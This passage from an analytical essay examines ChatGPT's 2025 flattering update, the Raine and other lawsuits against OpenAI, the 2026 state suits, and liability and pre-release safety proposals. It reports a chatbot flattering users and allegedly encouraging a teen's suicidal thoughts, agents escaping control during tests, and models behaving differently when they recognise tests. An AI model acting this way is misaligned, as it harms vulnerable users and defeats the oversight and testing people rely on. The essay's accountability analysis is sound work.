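| The experimenter can and will stop | OpenAI rolled the update back | Yes |
| The experimenter contains the risks | Nearly all users were exposed to the same fault at once | No |
| The experiment grows in deliberate steps | After a small trial, everyone got the update within about a day | No |
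| People don't get locked in | Few users resisted the return to the old version | Yes |
| Society can still recover from shocks | A few days of flattery probably did not change this | Probably |
| Benefits are reasonable to expect | OpenAI expected better answers, and trial users liked the update | Yes |
| Responsibilities are clear | OpenAI decided everything, but uneasy testers had no power to stop the launch | Partly |
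| Participants know about the experiment | OpenAI did not announce the update | No |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | None did, and no law required it | No |
| Participants can influence it | Users could rate answers and complain | Partly |
| Participants can leave | Users could leave ChatGPT, but did not know they had a reason to | Partly |
| Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particularly | Children and people in crisis got the update with everyone else | No |
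| Risks and benefits are fairly shared | Many users got a more pleasant chatbot, while people prone to delusions were in most danger | Doubtful |
| Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Most people suffered no lasting harm, but OpenAI announced no compensation for anyone who did | Partly |

The update does best on the conditions about being able to stop and reverse a release, which are easy to meet with a hosted model. It does badly on consent and on protecting vulnerable people, and a faster rollback would not have changed that.

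The failures are not equally serious. Asking a public body to approve every change in a chatbot's tone would take a lot of work and achieve little. Telling users about the update would have taken almost no effort, and might have helped OpenAI find the fault sooner. OpenAI later promised to announce subtle updates and to try some of them on volunteers first, which would meet several of the conditions it failed to meet.

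Some conditions also conflict. A developer that wants to protect people in crisis has to examine more private conversations, the practice the two ChatGPT users are suing over.

### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o early. They say the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm.

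OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer that November, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back years (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of service by using ChatGPT for self-harm. That rule doesn't show that a 16-year-old agreed to bear the risk if the safeguards failed, even though a company may reasonably forbid such use.

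Both sides may be right about parts of the record, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. A court would have to decide what the conversations show as a whole and whether they caused the death.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its flattering design affected people's mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases.

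These rulings organise the cases but do not decide who is right. A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, whereas someone suing for negligence has to prove carelessness. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", which would help it avoid strict liability.

A federal court in Florida has already considered this question in a case about another company's chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that her son died by suicide because of his conversations on Character.AI. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for her product liability claims because those claims concerned specific design features. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The judge let many of her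 claims go forward without finding that the design had caused the death, and the decision doesn't bind California's courts.

Bystanders may find it harder to win lawsuits than users' families. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow has argued that free-speech protections can't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

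A California appeals court recently refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google and other companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The case was about social media, not AI, but it may worry institutions that pay for harm to others. A school that wants a chatbot's developer to pay for extra counsellors, for example, could run into the same difficulty.

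### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. The states also allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and collected children's data without proper consent.

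The deception claims bear on whether users gave informed consent. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe when it had good reason to think otherwise, their permission was poorly informed. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

California's suit of 16 November is about testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". Its main example is the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

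In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards, and says the July attack did not affect customer data or its services. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its own customers' datasets. The suit is less than three weeks old, so the state's allegations remain unproven.

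California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money and profits wrongly gained, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. How a court counts violations could matter more than the amount of each penalty. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If a court instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million people as a separate violation, they would total $5 billion.

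In its suit, the state alleges that OpenAI's tests themselves put the public at risk. This complicates the case against early release, because critics usually want developers to do more testing before they release a model.

### Making the developer pay

Liability would shift the cost back to developers by making them compensate the people they harm. In the earlier example, other people would lose $9.5 million if the developer skipped the $2 million test. If the developer had to repay the full amount, it would run the test. But many victims never learn that a model was involved, or can't prove it. Skipping the test is still cheaper for the developer unless victims recover at least 16% of their losses. If only 5% of the losses led to successful claims, courts would have to award more than three times the actual loss in those cases to make the test worthwhile for the developer.

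Proving a defect is also hard. Plaintiffs often try to show that a safer design was feasible, but even developers can't fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, as Amodei said of generative AI in a quote the National Law Review published in 2025. Families can avoid some of this problem by challenging features that OpenAI could plainly have changed, such as whether the software ends a conversation about suicide. The company's internal records may also show which safeguards it considered.

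The main objection to strict liability is that it could make developers too cautious. If a chatbot's medical advice helps 10,000 people and harms one, the developer may have to compensate the person harmed but can't charge the others the full value of the help they received. The developer might therefore stop the chatbot from answering medical questions. Negligence rules reduce this danger, but they leave victims uncompensated for harm from faults that a careful developer would have missed.

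A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims would get paid even if a developer went bankrupt. Insurers could charge less to developers that test thoroughly. But they would have little past data for calculating a fair price, and claims could arrive all at once. A car insurer with a million customers can expect few of them to crash in the same week, whereas a faulty update can reach every user of a chatbot within a day. Insurers would therefore cap what they pay, and victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

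A compensation fund could pay people without making them prove that a company was at fault. The United States does this for vaccine injuries, using a small tax on each dose. Charging $1 a year for each of 500 million chatbot users would pay for 2,000 awards of $250,000 each year. The fund would still have to decide which injuries a chatbot had caused, which is much harder for depression than for a bowel obstruction a few days after a vaccination. A flat charge would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one. Charging more to companies with worse records would help, though it would reward companies that overlook their own faults.

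### Proving safety first

Compensation comes too late for someone who has died. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show beforehand that certain risks are below limits set by a regulator. The proposal draws on industries such as nuclear power. A developer would provide technical evidence about its model and evidence about its own organisation, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies. The duty would cover development as well as release, so it could have applied to OpenAI's tests in July.

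Requiring evidence of safety before release would shift the burden of finding faults back to the developer, before anyone else is exposed to them. If the evidence were missing or unclear, the developer would have to wait. Under most current rules, the public bears the risk until the evidence is clear.

Critics can object that developers may be unable to prove a model safe before release. Suppose a regulator allowed at most one serious harm in 100 million conversations. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on ordinary tests would need 300 million realistic conversations with no such harm to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, and a model that recognised the tests might behave differently after release. A regulator could accept less direct evidence, such as proof that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but it would need experts who could spot weak arguments. Developers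 would choose much of the evidence themselves, and large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Strict limits would also delay useful models.

These objections are good reasons to reserve the duty for severe risks. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and at present the developer often decides for everyone. Nobody can ask every bystander for permission before a release, but a limit set by an elected legislature, or by a regulator that answers to one, would at least give some say to bystanders and to the people who would lose by waiting.
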